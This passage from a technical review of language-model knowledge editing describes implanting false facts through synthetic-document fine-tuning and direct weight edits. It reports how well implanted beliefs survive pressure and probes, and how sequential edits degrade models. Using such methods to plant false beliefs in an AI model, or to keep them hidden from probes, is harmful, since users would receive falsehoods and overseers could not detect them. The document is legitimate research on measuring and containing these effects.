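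Some tests checked whether the model used the false fact without being asked about it. For instance, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests put pressure on the model, such as by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against it for four turns. A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements also classified the implanted statements as true or false.

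| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it under pressure | Probe classifies it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Often gives it up | Mostly |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | No |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Synthetic documents worked less well for the absurd statements. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Qwen3 32B kept the more plausible implanted statements roughly as well when it reasoned for 1,200 tokens as when it reasoned briefly.

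A stricter probe could still tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to detect the false ones. When the facts were implanted by training on synthetic documents, the probes missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. They caught most of the others. But a probe can pick up traces of the training process, so detection doesn't prove that the model treats a statement as false.

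Variety in the training text seems to matter most. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from a larger set of distinct prompts, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much better in indirect tasks. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. ROME-style updates are probably not limited by their small size, because a rank-1 LoRA adapter also implanted facts well after ten passes through the documents.

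The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which needs each claim to have a short subject and object. Many of the claims, such as the exact margin of Kansas's 2022 vote on an abortion amendment, don't fit that format. The results are better evidence about editing in complicated stories than about simple edits, such as changing which city a tower is in.

Training a model on synthetic documents can make it bring up the implanted subject in conversations only distantly related to it. Mixing in web text or starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Generating the documents with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80 per fact.

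### Facts that should stay the same

The earlier examples of unwanted change involved other entities with similar keys, or words that belong only to an erased subject. RippleEdits shows that edits also damage other facts about the edited entity. SWEA scored 41% on the relation-specificity questions, all of which the model had answered correctly before the edit, so its edits broke more than half of the other facts tested. ROME and MEMIT did only slightly better.

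CounterFact's specificity score, on which SWEA did well, doesn't measure this damage because it covers only neighbouring entities. The damage probably occurs because SWEA's vectors apply to every question about the entity. Li and colleagues suspect that the optimisation also introduces unintended information.

The problem persists in newer work. AlphaEdit kept 60% of the other facts in the *SUIT* test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 41% to 65% for ordinary language models and 51% to 73% for diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

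All these tests depend on a list of questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tried to cover more ground with EVK-Bench, which tests points in embedding space that correspond to no actual text. They take a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, and run the result through the model before and after editing. The score is

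embedding stability = cos(h_before, h_after)

where h is the hidden state at the last token. They multiply it by 100, so a model that hasn't changed scores 100. A second score, text stability, makes the same comparison on real prompts related to the edited fact.

Their remedy, EVK-Edit, adds a penalty to AlphaEdit for any change in the model's predictions on such noisy prompts. These are the results after 1,000 CounterFact edits:

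| Model | Method | Generalisation | Specificity | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 95.1 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| | EVK-Edit | 94.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 95.5 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| | EVK-Edit | 94.4 | 80.5 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 91.8 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| | EVK-Edit | 90.4 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

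Liu and colleagues argue that standard tests overestimate how well edits stay contained, since methods with over 90% efficacy have much lower stability. But efficacy only measures whether the intended edit worked. Specificity, which measures whether related facts that should stay the same do so, had already shown damage. In Llama 3, for example, specificity fell from 90.0% in the unedited model to 77.2% with AlphaEdit.

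What counts as a good stability score is also unclear. When the noise falls only on the relation, the prompt still names the Eiffel Tower, and some of the noisy prompts may still mean roughly "is in". A successful edit should change the hidden state for those prompts. We also can't tell from a cosine similarity of 0.83 whether any answer changed.

The remedy helps a little. It raised embedding stability by one or two points and specificity by two or three, but lowered generalisation by about one point. Scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

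### What thousands of edits do to a model

Keeping a model up to date for years means editing the same few matrices many times. According to *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), researchers had found by 2024 that ROME and MEMIT caused a catastrophic loss of general ability within a few hundred successive edits. AlphaEdit then raised the limit to about 3,000 edits.

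*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) proposed an early explanation, which is that the accumulated changes disturb stored facts unrelated to the edits. It tracked the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. When this ratio is high, a small error in the input can become a large error in the output.

Later studies focused on the size of the edited matrix, usually measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that all four kinds of editor tested on GPT-2 XL increased the norm. The other layers' matrices stayed the same size, and scores on eight general tests declined. Gupta and colleagues applied up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original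 norm with MEMIT and to twice with AlphaEdit.

Growth in an edited matrix could do harm because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. A matrix ten times as large produces much larger outputs, which outweigh the other layers' contributions. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". It makes the model more likely to output the edited facts, but the model needs the other layers for everything else it does.

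Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, worked out why the growth accelerates. For a ROME-style edit with C set to the identity matrix, the squared norm after edit n is

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where k is the entity's key, v_old is the layer's current output for it and v_new is the output that the editor wants. In the earlier two-dimensional example, W was the identity matrix, with a squared norm of 2, and the edit changed the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (3, 1). The squared lengths of those outputs are 1 and 10, so the squared norm of W rises by 9, to 11.

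The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one, and on average it is longer. The editor finds v_new by adding a correction to v_old, which equals Wk. A larger matrix therefore leads to longer values, which enlarge the matrix further. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm would be about 12 times as large after 5,000 edits. In Llama 3 and GPT-J, the growth with MEMIT was close to exponential.

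The proposed fix, norm-anchor scaling (NAS), takes one line of code. Before each edit, it rescales v_new to the typical length of such vectors in the unedited model and keeps the direction the same. Liu, Zhu and colleagues then inserted all 20,877 CounterFact edits into Llama 3 8B, one at a time:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
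| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| NAS | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

MEMIT's scores are no better than guessing. NAS prevents that collapse by changing only the length of the new values, which is fairly good evidence that their growth is a cause of the failure. But specificity still fell by 29 points with NAS, so the model now gets many facts about neighbouring entities wrong. The advantage of NAS was also smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit performed much better, with slightly higher generalisation than NAS (58.4% against 55.1%).

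*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to interference with the matrix's largest singular directions. Its method protects those directions, which indirectly slows the growth of the norm. Gupta and colleagues point to overfitting as well as norm growth. Unedited Llama 3 gives facts it learned in training an average probability of 49%, compared with 75% to 99% for edited facts. Stopping the optimisation as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one raised AlphaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits from 72.7% to 88.4%. Their full method, ENCORE, combines this early stopping with a limit on the norm.

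Several newer methods control the accumulated change more directly. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal one instead of adding an update, which leaves its norm unchanged. *BetaEdit* (2026) extends AlphaEdit's restriction to unused directions so that it also covers the record of earlier edits. *HiEdit* (2026) attributes the collapse to frequent updates to the same parameters and uses reinforcement learning to avoid it. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports that Llama 3 still wrote coherent text after 15,000 edits, and Qwen2.5 after 5,000.

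*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that a version of MEMIT that accounts for earlier edits only delays the failure. At around 6,000 edits, the norm jumped and accuracy on a language-understanding test dropped sharply. The paper recommends updates equivalent to inserting all the facts in one batch.

| Source of the method | Successive edits | General abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
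| Gupta and colleagues (ENCORE) | 10,000 | No loss across six tests |
| *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* | 4,000 | Preserved |
| *BetaEdit* | 10,000 | Preserved on the MMLU exam questions |
| *HiEdit* | 10,000 | Close to the unedited model on most tests |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | 10,000 | Preserved on language understanding |

The methods' developers produced these results themselves, mostly on models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. General tests don't measure damage to other facts, as NAS's low specificity shows.

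The established editors can fail after far fewer edits than such comparisons suggest. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method with their published settings, except that it estimated MEMIT's C from a smaller sample. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored about 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing. AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 27.5%, MEMIT on Mistral 24.3% and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral 21.3%, while MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%. The AlphaEdit result is hard to reconcile with AlphaEdit's good scores on Qwen2.5 after 20,877 edits, so implementation details probably matter a lot.

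Edit success stayed at 100% throughout these runs and answers about neighbouring entities looked normal, so someone who checked only the edits would not have noticed that the model was ruined.
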